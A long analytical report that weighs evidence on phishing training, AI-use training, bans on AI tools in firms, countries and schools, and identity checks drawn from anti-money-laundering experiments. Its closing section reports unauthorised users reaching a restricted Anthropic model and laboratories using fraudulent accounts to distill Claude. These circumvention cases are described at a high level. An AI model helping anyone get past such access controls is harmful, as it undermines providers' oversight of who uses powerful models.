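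Training made no significant difference. In the trained groups, 10.5% of people clicked, compared with 9.8% in the control group. The trained groups reported the email to the security team slightly more often, at 9.7% against 8.9%, but that difference could also be due to chance.

The control group was too small to support the claim in the paper's title, because the company needed most employees to complete the training to meet its legal obligations. With only 462 untrained people, of whom about 45 clicked, the margin of error is nearly three percentage points either way. The result is therefore compatible with a benefit as large as the one in San Diego, no benefit, or slight harm. It is evidence against the large improvements that would make training a strong defence.

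Training may have helped with the hardest lures. Its effect on clicks was nine to ten points more favourable for hard emails than for easy ones, which trained people seemed to click more often than the control group did. If the difference is real, it matters because attackers can now use AI to write emails without the spelling mistakes that give easy lures away. But probably only about 170 people in the control group received a hard lure, so the finding needs a larger test.

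Small samples can be misleading. In an earlier poster, Rozema and Davis (2025) said that interactive training had increased reporting by 37% among about 4,000 employees, apparently from the same trial. In the full sample, the increase was about 11% and no longer statistically significant.

### Reminders compared with instruction

Embedded training gives people information, reminds them that phishing exists and may make them worry about what happens if they fail again. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They randomly divided 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland into nine groups and sent them three lures over six weeks.

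Three of the groups are enough to compare instruction with reminders. When people in the first group entered their details on a fake website, they saw a training page. People in the second group got an email the next morning warning that they would have to take a course if they failed again. The company did not tell people in the third group that they had failed. The table shows how often people who fell for at least one lure repeated the mistake.

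| | No response | Training page | Warning email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on two lures | 37.0% | 33.1% | 26.5% |
| Clicked on all three | 15.0% | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Entered details twice | 23.6% | 21.2% | 14.0% |
| Entered details all three times | 7.9% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The warning email worked at least as well as the training page. It reduced clicks significantly compared with both the training page and no response, while the training page did not reduce them significantly compared with no response. Both measures reduced how often people entered their details, but the most striking figures in the table involve very few people. About ten people in the group that received no response entered their details all three times, compared with one in the training group and two in the warning group.

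Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works mainly as a reminder. In their interviews with 25 employees, even those who had failed repeatedly said they had learned nothing new from the training, so the problem seemed to be attention more than knowledge. But the warning email was also a threat, and the company sent a copy to the employee's manager. Some people may have become more careful because their manager knew about the mistake, and a friendly reminder might have achieved less.

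Other changes to the programme did not help. Staff who could win a box of chocolates for reporting lures fell for them as often as before, and people learned no more when the training arrived a day later, when they might have had more time to read it. Compulsory training for those who had failed twice did not significantly improve results either.

A short message before an attack might also make people more alert. In *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues (2026) tested this at a Norwegian hospital. They gave some staff a message designed to make them notice the conflict between knowing about phishing and clicking anyway. In a later test, 44% of these staff clicked on the lure, compared with 65% of a control group and 53% of 753 other staff who had not seen the message either. The gap between the first two groups would be remarkable if it held up, but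 they had only 66 people in total, and the result is compatible with anything from a reduction in clicking of about 45 points to a small increase.

The most effective reminder in these trials appeared on the suspicious email itself. In their 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues added a warning to some of the lures. People clicked 3,964 times on lures without a warning, 1,427 times on lures with a short one and 1,289 times on lures with a longer one that listed the reasons for suspicion. The difference between the two warnings was not significant, so nearly all of the reduction in clicks came from telling people to be careful with that particular email.

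A warning like this is easier to use than a course because it appears when the person has to decide. It also picks out the email that deserves attention, which people would otherwise have to do themselves. However, the warnings in the trial appeared on emails that the company knew to be fake. A real filter sometimes flags legitimate messages, and people who see too many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

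Staff can also help one another. The company gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and they kept using it throughout the 15 months. About 10% of the reports on a lure arrived within five minutes. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker sent an email to 100 people in a company of 1,000, 8 to 25 of them would report it, and at least one would probably do so within five minutes. The security team could then remove the email from other inboxes. This works even if most employees learn nothing, because only a few need to report the email.

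### The evidence in favour of training

Many studies have found larger benefits, particularly in laboratories. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies*, a 2021 review, lists several. In a 2008 study of 311 people, embedded training still helped a week later. In a 2015 study of 40 people, a game improved performance, while ordinary training material did not. But another small study, a 2013 test of a training video with 101 people, found no improvement.

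Tóth (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 organisations for a year as they received training and over 13,000 lures. The lures' success rate halved within six months, a much larger change than in San Diego. Perhaps continuous training works better than a page that people close after a few seconds. But the fall is convincing evidence for the training only if untrained people who received the same emails improved less.

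*Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations* reports improvement from training in which employees practise skills. It criticises the usual annual courses because staff passively watch slides or videos, employers rarely check whether the courses work, and people struggle to apply what they learned. This is a fair complaint about the training that most trials have tested. Phishing courses may fail because they are badly designed, and better ones may succeed.

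*The Utility of Information Security Training and Education on Cybersecurity Incidents* (Kweon, Lee and colleagues, 2021) covers 7,089 Korean organisations and measures real security incidents, which matter more than clicks on fake emails. Organisations with more training had fewer incidents. Training may have prevented some incidents, but organisations that spend a lot on it probably also spend more on security software and specialist staff, which could account for the difference.

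Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined the results of 69 studies of security training, expressing each effect in standard deviations so that different tests could be compared. For knowledge, attitudes and similar outcomes, the average effect was 1.02, so a typical trained person did better than about 85% of untrained people. For behaviour, the average effect was only 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80.

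Prümmer told Cybersecurity Dive that trainers have become very good at changing what comes before behaviour, but not behaviour itself. The second half is a little too strong, because the combined studies leave the effect on behaviour uncertain, with an interval that includes both zero and a substantial benefit. The large trials narrow that range. Converted to the same unit, the effect of embedded training in San Diego was only about 0.06.

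### Why the studies disagree

The laboratory studies and workplace trials tested people in different situations. Laboratory volunteers had agreed to spend time on training (15 minutes in one early study), whereas employees with full inboxes tend to close the training page. The laboratory results are therefore good evidence that people can learn to recognise phishing, but not that they will do so at work.

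Proofpoint, which sells phishing training and supplied the platform for the San Diego trial, accepts that large randomised trials have found almost no benefit. It argues that the difference between laboratory and workplace only partly explains this. That is true, but Proofpoint has a commercial reason to look for a more hopeful explanation.

Many workplace studies have no untrained group, so they can't separate learning from a change in the lures. San Diego's control group never saw a training page after a click, yet 31.0% of them clicked on the vacation policy email and only 1.6% on the Outlook one. A company that sent the first email in January and the second in June could report in good faith that its training had cut clicks by 95%, since few managers know in advance which lure will fool more people.

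Click-rate targets also give employers an incentive to choose easy lures. Rozema and Davis point out that a company can meet a 2% target this way, which makes its staff look better prepared than they are. In their trial, 7.0% of people clicked on easy lures and 15.0% on hard ones. To find out whether its training works, a company should send the same lures to trained and untrained people at the same time.

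Comparing people who saw a training page with people who didn't creates the opposite problem, because only those who click see the page. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 campaigns at a university. Employees who had clicked on one lure clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not. People who click once are more likely to click again anyway, perhaps because they get more email or know less about computers, so the gap doesn't show that the training page more than doubled the risk.

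After accounting for such differences, Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click followed by training raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They attribute most of the original gap to lasting differences between people. They cannot isolate the effect of the training, because everyone who clicked saw a training page. They also find that the extra risk largely disappeared after pages that used emotional language or urged people to report suspicious emails. This idea is worth testing, but each lure had its own page, so the page's effect is hard to separate from the lure's.

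The measured effect of training can also depend on how long researchers wait before testing people. Ho and colleagues cite one study in which the benefit of a training session was gone after one month, and others in which it was gone after four or five. A test one week after a course may therefore find a real benefit that is of little use to an employer who repeats the course once a year.

The evidence is fairly consistent once these problems are taken into account. The usual phishing training probably prevents a small share of mistakes, and the best-designed trials do not support the larger claims. Employers may still have other reasons to run it, such as teaching new employees where the reporting button is or getting a certificate that the company may need for its insurance.

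### Training people to use AI

There is much less direct evidence on AI training. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some used GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model at the time), and some used GPT-4 after an overview of how to write good prompts. On tasks that suited the model, AI made the consultants faster and improved their work.

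The researchers also set a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those with GPT-4 and the overview. The training seems to have made overreliance worse, perhaps because people who had just learned to use the tool trusted it more.

The experiment tested only one task, with a model that is now long out of date. The overview also taught people mainly how to get more out of GPT-4, so the experiment provides little evidence about courses that teach people to check its answers. Still, it gives employers a reason to be careful with courses that promise both productivity and safety, because employees may remember the part that saves time and forget the part about checking.

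Elangovan and colleagues tested a browser extension that is closer to a reminder. It raised awareness but did not clearly change behaviour. Prümmer and colleagues found the same gap between attitudes and behaviour in security training.

Surveys can make AI training look harmful even when it works. In June 2026, CIO.com reported a survey finding that trained staff used unauthorised AI tools more often than untrained staff. Training may make people more confident and so more willing to experiment. But employers are also likely to train the people who use AI most, who have more opportunities to break the rules.

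This effect can be large, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 40% of heavy AI users and 10% of light users use unauthorised tools, and a course cuts both rates by a quarter, to 30% and 7.5%. If 60% of trained staff but only 20% of untrained staff are heavy users, then 21% of trained staff will use unauthorised tools, compared with 16% of untrained staff. The trained staff look worse even though the course reduced unauthorised use among both heavy and light users.

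Two other explanations are possible. An employer may have introduced the course because it found staff using unauthorised tools. People who have taken it may also know better which tools are unauthorised, and so be more likely to report using them. To find out whether training causes the difference, an employer would have to choose at random who takes the course first, then compare what the two groups do.

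### How far the phishing results carry over

Training could work better against careless AI use than against phishing. A phisher designs each email to get past whatever the staff have learned, but nobody is trying to trick a clerk into pasting clients' records into a chatbot, and the rule against it is simple. Some employees may also not know which tools their employer has approved or what happens to the data, and a short course can tell them.

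On the other hand, an employee gains nothing by clicking on a phishing link, whereas using an unauthorised chatbot may save an hour of work. For someone who knowingly breaks the rule to meet a deadline, an approved tool that does the job as well would probably help more than another explanation of the rule.

Checking a chatbot's answers is like spotting a phishing email. An invented court case looks much like a real one, just as a good phishing email looks like an ordinary message, and most of the answers a person checks will be fine. People who know that chatbots make things up can still stop checking. The phishing trials suggest that a training course will do little to prevent this inattention and that a warning on doubtful answers would do more. Software would have to identify those answers, which is harder than recognising a suspicious link.

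Warnings look more promising for data leaks. Software can detect many card numbers, patient records and passwords before an employee sends them to a chatbot, and can prompt the employee to confirm that they mean to share them. Like the warnings on suspicious emails, this prompt would appear at the right moment and point to a specific risk. An employer could also make it easy to report an accidental leak, so the security team can quickly have the data deleted or change an exposed password.

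Small benefits from training may be worth more in AI use than in phishing. An attacker who fails with nine employees can succeed with the tenth, but most careless leaks are separate events, so preventing a tenth of them prevents roughly a tenth of the harm. A course on responsible AI that worked as well as the embedded training in San Diego would prevent 9.5% of incidents. In the earlier example, it would save $9.5 million a year and cost $10 million. A slightly cheaper course would be worth buying, and so would one that people finished.

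Detecting an effect this small takes a very large trial. Suppose 5% of untrained staff cause an incident each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a course that prevents a tenth of these incidents, an employer would need about 28,000 people in each group. If the course halved the number of incidents, about 900 in each group would be enough. A single company can therefore detect a very large benefit, but only a large government or a group of employers could detect a modest one.

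Pennsylvania cannot compare trained users with untrained ones, because its staff must finish the course before they can use ChatGPT. It could still give half of its new users a different course, or add warnings about sensitive data to half of the accounts, and compare what each group sends to the chatbot.

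## What happens when employers, schools and governments ban AI tools

An employer that doubts its staff will use an AI tool carefully can ban it. Security companies often warn that people will keep using a banned tool where the employer can't see them. If so, the employer loses the benefits of AI without removing the risk. Samsung Electronics has tried both a ban and wide access.

### Samsung from 2023 to 2026

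DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* describes how Samsung engineers accidentally exposed some of the company's source code in 2023 by putting it into a public chatbot. Samsung banned generative AI tools that year in response to such leaks, according to *Samsung mete ChatGPT a toda su plantilla* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. The company encouraged staff to use its own AI platform, Gauss, instead.

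Samsung loosened its restrictions in stages. On 12 June 2026, its appliance division began to let employees use ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude, but its chip division had not yet set a date for doing so (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*). Ten days later, Samsung made a deal with OpenAI to supply ChatGPT Enterprise and the coding agent Codex to every employee in Korea and to the appliance division's staff worldwide (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI lands Samsung as major ChatGPT Enterprise customer*). By August, one of Samsung's chip businesses had also started using Claude Code, according to *Samsung's chip division is using Claude AI to speed up development* (Shaik, 2026).

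Samsung said it ended the ban to let employees choose the best tool for their work and to adopt AI faster. Neither Nam nor Lee reports how many people used outside chatbots during the ban, or whether any more code leaked, so it is unclear whether the ban failed. It may have worked well but become too much of a hindrance, because a programmer without a coding agent in 2026 loses much more than one without ChatGPT did in 2023.

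Samsung also changed the conditions that had led to the leak. ChatGPT Enterprise includes data protection and lets the company control who can use it. According to DNV, a business licence can also legally bar the provider from training its models on the customer's data. An engineer who pastes in the same code today still sends it to another company, but that company has promised to protect it, and Samsung is more likely to find out what she sent.

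### What surveys of shadow AI count

DNV, which works in cybersecurity, writes that bans "have not stopped adoption, only driven it out of sight". It cites a 2025 MIT study in which only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, while workers at more than 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. These figures don't test the claim, because a company without a subscription may not have banned AI tools. The 90% also seems to count companies rather than workers, so it could include companies where most people never use a chatbot. DNV says that about a quarter of organisations initially banned generative AI, but it does not say whether personal use there was higher or lower than elsewhere.

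Direct surveys of employees give very different results. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* covers a large Lenovo survey, and HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* covers the other three in the table.

| Sponsor | Who answered | What the survey counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 staff (December 2025 and January 2026) | Using AI outside the IT department's oversight | 20% to 33% |
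| PagerDuty | Office professionals (2026) | Entering work correspondence into public AI tools | 43% |
| Okta | Workers | Using AI tools the employer has not approved | 52% |
| Resume Now | 1,020 employees (May 2026) | Using personally sourced AI tools for work | 76% |

Chance explains little of this spread, since even the Resume Now survey has a margin of error of only about three percentage points. Differences in the questions explain more. Using a "personally sourced" tool doesn't necessarily mean breaking a rule. In the same survey, 52% of workers said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones, and 41% had received no tools, training or guidance at all. Many of them were not violating any policy when they used ChatGPT. Lenovo surveyed only large organisations, which are more likely to provide tools, and 22% of the AI users in its survey said their employer supplied none.

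Percentages can also refer to different groups. Verizon's figure of 67% for accounts outside the employer's control is about twice Lenovo's result, but it is a share of AI users only. As a share of all employees in Verizon's data, it is about 30%, which is within Lenovo's range.

Many survey sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they measure. Okta sells software that manages who can log in to what, and the Okta executive who told HCAMag that bans tend to backfire recommended identity-based controls. Lenovo sells workplace technology. These interests affect which questions the sponsors ask and which findings they promote, though they don't make the figures false. Lenovo also found that 70% of employees would be reassured by stricter policies on AI use, which is inconvenient for opponents of strict rules (Help Net Security, *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*).

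The Nuffield Trust, a British health think tank, has no such product to sell. In its December 2025 survey of family doctors, which DNV cites, 28% used AI in their clinical practice. Of all the doctors surveyed, 11% used only public tools and another 4% used both public tools and ones meant for organisations. So more than half of the doctors who used AI were using public tools at least some of the time, in a job that involves confidential records. This is good evidence that people use shadow AI in sensitive work, but it doesn't show that bans caused them to.

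### Why a high rate does not prove that a ban failed

To judge a ban, we need to know how many people would have used the tool without it. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and no rules on AI, and 600 of them use chatbots through personal accounts. The company then bans chatbots, and 350 people stop using them while 250 carry on. A survey would now find a quarter of the staff using forbidden tools, up from zero when nothing was forbidden, even though the ban reduced the number of users by 58%.

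The remaining use could be more dangerous than before. DNV points out that when somebody uses a chatbot on a personal device, the company has no log of what they sent and can't investigate a leak properly. But in the example, each of the 250 remaining users would have to cause more than 2.4 times as much harm as the average user did before the ban to cancel out the drop in users. That might happen if the company used to notice leaked passwords quickly and change them. It is less likely for a trade secret, which the company may be unable to protect once it has leaked.

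A bigger problem may be that a ban stops the people who posed the least risk. Cautious employees are probably the first to obey, and they were already the least likely to paste in a client's records. If the 250 who carried on had been causing 80% of the incidents, the ban would prevent only the other 20%, even though it cut the number of users by more than half.

Surveys can also make a ban look better than it is, because people may not admit to breaking a rule. Network records avoid this problem. A company could count visits to chatbots for several months before and after a ban, and compare the change with that at a similar company without a ban. But the records would miss anyone who had switched to a phone outside the company's network, as critics of bans predict people will. The company would also have to track the harm the ban was meant to prevent, for example by counting the exposed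 passwords and client files it found.

An employer could test whether approved tools reduce the use of personal accounts by introducing the tools in a few departments at a time, in random order. It could then compare personal account use in departments that have the tools and departments still waiting for them. Samsung similarly opened access in stages, but its chip division, which has valuable secrets, differs from its appliance division in too many ways for a fair comparison.

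### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI disabled access for users in Italy (*Beyond Code*, 2025). Access returned four weeks later.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied how Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT affected programmers. They followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where people store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. They compared how output changed after the ban in Italy and in the other two countries, which removes effects common to all three.

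Kreitmeir and Raschky's preferred measure of output was whether a programmer published a software release on a given day. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban. They found no significant difference over the next three business days.

The estimate that output halved is uncertain. Releases are rare, with about a 2.4% chance of one on any given day, and the margin of error allows for a fall of anywhere from roughly a tenth to nine-tenths. Three other measures of GitHub activity showed no significant change, and programmers who listed no organisation showed none on any measure. Kreitmeir and Raschky had a reason to prefer releases, which represent finished work, but when researchers test four measures on two groups, one of the eight results may look significant by chance.

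Kreitmeir and Raschky think output recovered because people found ways around the ban. In national data, they found more interest in tools for bypassing internet blocks, and more use of one such tool, than trends in other EU countries would predict. However, these figures do not show what people used the tools for, or whether the people using them were the programmers whose output had recovered. Those programmers may instead have gone back to working without ChatGPT, or switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that remained available throughout, as *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out.

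The ban failed to restrict the programmers' access if they got back into ChatGPT, but it succeeded if they adapted by working without it or using Copilot. Output data alone cannot show which happened. The authority also objected to how OpenAI collected personal data, so it may have cared more about putting pressure on the company than about how many Italians stopped using the chatbot.

### ChatGPT in science where it was unavailable

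In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) tried to measure actual use of ChatGPT. OpenAI does not offer it in several countries, including China, Russia and Iran. If this restriction worked, scientists in those countries should have used ChatGPT less than scientists elsewhere.

Bao and colleagues looked for signs of ChatGPT use in preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal publishes them. They took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained software to tell the two versions apart. The software learned to recognise word patterns typical of early versions of ChatGPT, such as overuse of "delve". The team then applied it to preprints from around the world.

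By August 2023, the software detected ChatGPT in about 22% of preprints from China, compared with 11% from countries where it was legally available. Over the whole period to March 2024, after allowing for differences between fields, the rate where ChatGPT was unavailable was 7.9 percentage points higher in biology and medicine and 2.2 points higher on a preprint server for physics, mathematics and computing.

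In about the first two months after ChatGPT's release, when it had no major public rival, use did not differ significantly between restricted countries and others. On the physics and computing server, use seemed to be 2.1 percentage points lower in the restricted countries, but most of that gap may have been an error, because the share of preprints flagged by the detection software was already 1.7 points lower in those countries before ChatGPT existed.

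Bao and colleagues conclude that the restriction was ineffective in science. The data show that it didn't make ChatGPT use rare, but they don't show how common use would have been without it. Scientists in China have more reason to want help with English than scientists in Britain. If scientists in China would otherwise have used ChatGPT twice as much as those in Britain, equal use in the first two months would mean that the restriction had halved their use during that time.

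To deal with this, the researchers compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. Use was again slightly higher in the restricted countries over the whole period. This comparison is fairer, though the countries may still differ in how much pressure they put on scientists to publish in English. The result also mostly reflects China, which produced more than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries.

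The method also measures only writing. Scientists with legal access might have used ChatGPT more for programming or analysis, which would not show up in an abstract. Some of the later text could have come from other models, although the gap appeared before China's first major legal chatbot opened to the public at the end of August 2023. Bao and colleagues also note that scientists may be unusually skilled at finding workarounds and motivated to look for them.

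An employer that bans AI tools can discipline staff and monitor company computers, whereas OpenAI could only refuse to serve people in certain places. The study is better evidence about restrictions by country than about company rules. It also covers people who wanted help with their writing rather than people planning an attack.

### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

The two largest school districts in the United States have now restricted AI twice. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York blocked it on school devices and networks the following month. But Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace the chatbot by May 2023, and that Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy that August.

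On 2 September 2026, both districts announced new one-year restrictions. New York's pause covers all student use of AI in school up to eighth grade (about age 14), affecting about 600,000 children, or two-thirds of its students (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). High schools may use AI only in a few settings, such as AI literacy classes, career courses and five pilot programmes. Students with disabilities who need the technology to take part in lessons are exempt.

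The Los Angeles school district barred all of its roughly 378,000 students from using generative AI on its devices. It uses software to block the tools on school laptops and tablets, according to LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026). Students can still use them on a phone or home computer if they have one.

New York's rules are harder to enforce than a block on a single website, because AI is now part of many ordinary programs. The city said it would withdraw 38 programs or turn off their AI features. The chancellor, Kamar Samuels, acknowledged that there might be more, since companies keep adding AI to existing software (Gould, 2026, *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*). The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said the city would trust staff to comply. The head of the teachers' union objected that this could leave teachers to police the software. For schoolwork done at home, the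 city is relying partly on parents.

After a month, *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms* (Gould, 2026) found that students complained mostly about adults using AI. Teachers had used it to make slideshows and quizzes, and one school had put up an AI-generated poster of its mascot. The rules seem to allow all of this, since they permit staff to use AI for planning and administration. These accounts show that some students want a stricter ban, but not whether students now use AI less. Neither district has yet reported a measured effect on students' AI use or learning.

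When results arrive, people should judge each ban by its purpose. An employer that wants to protect its source code gains nothing from a ban if an engineer pastes the code into a chatbot on a phone. A primary school that wants children to practise arithmetic without a chatbot achieves this during lessons, even if they use one at home. A ban is much weaker for homework, because students can use AI at home and teachers find it difficult to prove. One student told Gould that AI-detection software is often wrong, so strict enforcement could also punish students who obeyed the rules.

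Any high school in New York can apply to host one of the city's pilots, and officials will choose among the applicants. If more schools apply than the city can accept, it could learn from the pilots by choosing schools by lottery and then comparing work that students write under supervision in the selected and rejected schools. A comparison of this year's results with last year's would be much harder to interpret because the city also introduced limits on screen time in September.

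### When an approved alternative helps

DNV recommends giving employees an approved tool that is easier to reach than the unapproved ones. This seems sensible, but an approved tool also attracts people who would have obeyed a ban, and they can make mistakes with it.

Suppose the company with 1,000 employees replaces its ban with an approved chatbot. Now 700 people use the chatbot, and only 100 still use personal accounts, down from 250. If each chatbot user causes a tenth as much harm as someone using a personal account, the total harm equals that of 170 personal-account users, about a third less than under the ban. If each causes a quarter as much harm, the total equals that of 275 personal-account users, slightly more than under the ban. The company may still prefer the chatbot, because 700 people are getting more work done.

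The result depends on how much safer the approved tool is and how many people stop using their personal accounts, both of which an employer can influence. Keeping the provider from training on company data helps prevent leaks, but it doesn't stop a chatbot from inventing facts, and staff may trust its answers more because their employer chose it. Few people will give up their personal accounts for an approved tool that works badly. Samsung offered Gauss during its ban and still decided that its staff needed a wider choice.

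Some people may avoid even a good approved tool because their employer can see what they type. In Lenovo's survey, 17% of employees did not believe their employer's AI tools protected their privacy and personal data, according to HCAMag. An employer that wants them to switch to its approved tools has to explain what it records and who can read it.

An approved alternative works best when the user and the institution want the same thing, as they usually do when an employee is trying to meet a deadline. A student who wants to avoid writing an essay won't be satisfied with an approved tutor that only gives hints. Having that student write the essay in class without a computer would probably be more effective than either a ban or a better chatbot.

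## Do identity checks keep the wrong people out?

In the earlier example of a tool with 100 malicious users, an identity check failed to stop 70 of them. Forty passed the check, and 30 were rejected but found an equally good tool elsewhere. Better vetting can keep more attackers out of a provider's own model, but stopping those who go elsewhere needs a different remedy, because vetting has no effect on a rival model that anyone can download.

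### Asking customers for identification

Finance has the longest record of identity checks. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules apply to banks and also to firms that set up companies for clients. Some of these companies are shells, which do no real business but can own property and hold bank accounts. A criminal can use one to hide who owns stolen money. The international standard, set by an intergovernmental body called the Financial Action Task Force, requires that investigators be able to trace a shell company to its real owner. Findley, Nielson and Sharman point out in *Global Shell Games* that compliance depends mainly on the firms that set up the companies, not on governments.

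*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers tested almost 3,800 firms around the world in 2010 and 2011 by posing as customers. They invented 21 consultants and sent the firms 7,146 emails. Each email requested a shell company and asked what it would cost and which identity documents the firm required.

Most firms did not answer. In 22% of the replies, the firm offered a company without asking for any identification. Zimmerman, in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, reports that in 48% of replies the firm did not demand proper identification, but this includes firms that asked for a copy of a passport without requiring a certified one. The 22% is a better measure of how often there was no check at all, since even an uncertified copy may give the police a name to start from.

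On average, a customer had to approach about 11 firms to get an offer of an untraceable company. The average was about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and more than 25 in offshore financial centres, where firms checked more carefully. Rich countries had pressed these centres to adopt stricter laws. Jurisdictions with stricter laws tended to have better checks, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation in how well firms checked.

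The number of firms matters as much as how careful each one is. About 8.7% of the emails led to an offer without identification. If each approach independently had that chance of success, a criminal who tried 20 firms would have an 84% chance of finding one that didn't ask for identification, compared with 24% for a criminal who could try only three. Few companies offer the strongest AI models, so an attacker has few chances to find one that fails to check. AI providers lose this advantage if resellers offer the same models with weaker checks.

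### Suspicious customers and reminders of the rules

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules are supposed to make firms look harder at riskier customers. To test this, the researchers randomly varied who the customer claimed to be. Outside the United States, 8.7% of emails from an ordinary customer led to an offer that required no identification. The figure was 8.9% for a customer who worked in government procurement in a corrupt country, and 5.4% for one whose nationality and job suggested a link to terrorism.

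Even the fall to 5.4% came mostly from firms not replying. Firms ignored 58% of emails from the suspicious customer, compared with 45% from the ordinary customer. Among the firms that did reply, 13% offered the suspicious customer an anonymous company, compared with 16% for the ordinary customer. Some firms may have ignored the email because they were suspicious, but those that answered were hardly any stricter. An AI provider that checks every passport in the same way likewise gives suspicious customers no extra scrutiny.

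Mentioning the international rule on identification in the emails made no significant difference. When the researchers told American firms that the tax authority enforced disclosure, however, the share of emails that led to an offer of anonymity fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. Zimmerman concludes that firms comply best when governments regulate and audit them. Verified access to AI tools may therefore need outside audits, since AI providers, like these firms, earn money from each customer they admit.

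The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after many countries had tightened their rules. This time, 10% of emails led to an offer that required no identification. The researchers had searched for firms differently and the industry had changed, so the small rise may not mean that checks had become weaker, but there was no sign of improvement.

The experiment measured only what firms offered by email, and some might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. It also could not measure how many criminals would have got through with a forged or borrowed passport, so a firm that passed the test could still have been easy to deceive.

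### What anti-money-laundering rules recover

Asking for identification is useful only if it reduces crime. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimates that money-laundering rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost more than a hundred times what they recover. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Pol warns that the data are poor and the findings "cannot be definitive".

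Defenders of the rules object to judging them by whether they stop crime completely. The head of Transparency International in New Zealand, responding to Pol's earlier work, told RNZ (2018) that it was unrealistic to expect this of tougher rules, which had at least made people more aware of corruption. Identity records also help investigators, who often can't get any further when a shell company turns up in a criminal case and nobody recorded its owner.

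Deterrence is the most important benefit that Pol's figures leave out. The amount seized doesn't include money that people never tried to launder because they feared being caught. If the rules prevented 1% of the $3 trillion in criminal income, that would be $30 billion, which is ten times the amount recovered but only a tenth of the compliance costs. To break even, the rules would have to prevent about a tenth of that income, assuming that each dollar of it does a dollar of harm.

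There is little evidence that identity checks greatly reduce crime. Sproat (2023), in *Is the UK's anti-money laundering regime "worth the candle"?*, finds that the British system, which includes identity checks, costs billions of pounds and has had no significant impact on drug trafficking or the revenue of organised criminals. An article for interest.co.nz counts arrests and seizures only as outputs of policing, while the intended outcome is less crime. The records from identity checks can help solve individual cases even if they do little to reduce crime as a whole.

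Money-laundering rules are a discouraging precedent for identity checks on AI, but the comparison is imperfect. A bank usually sees only payments, often after the crime, whereas an AI provider can see the requests that make up an attack and may be able to stop it. Access restrictions also aim to prevent a few extremely harmful attacks, while money-laundering rules have to affect huge numbers of ordinary crimes to make a difference.

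### Unauthorised users of Claude

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but a handful of unauthorised people used the model on the day Anthropic announced it and still had access about two weeks later, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating.

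David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. If 3,000 people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider use the model, the chance that at least one of them does is about 95%. Lindner also inferred that China already had access, but a leak to a few hobbyists is weak evidence for that.

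The incident shows that a provider can vet organisations carefully and still lose control of who uses its model, but not that the restriction was useless. A public release would have given the model to every attacker who wanted it, including people much more dangerous than this group. Because the model was hosted, Anthropic could also cut off the group's access once it found out how they were getting in.

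Many more people got around the restrictions on Anthropic's ordinary models. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three AI laboratories, including the Chinese company Moonshot, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It accused them of distillation, or training one model on another's answers. By September, Anthropic said it had identified seven China-based laboratories doing this, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

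These accounts got around checks on ordinary customers and a ban on users in certain countries, so they aren't evidence that people can easily deceive a programme that requires company records and client references. They do show that letting the wrong customer in can help create a substitute for Claude. If a laboratory copies some of Claude's abilities into a downloadable model, people who never had a Claude account can use those abilities, and Anthropic can't withdraw them.

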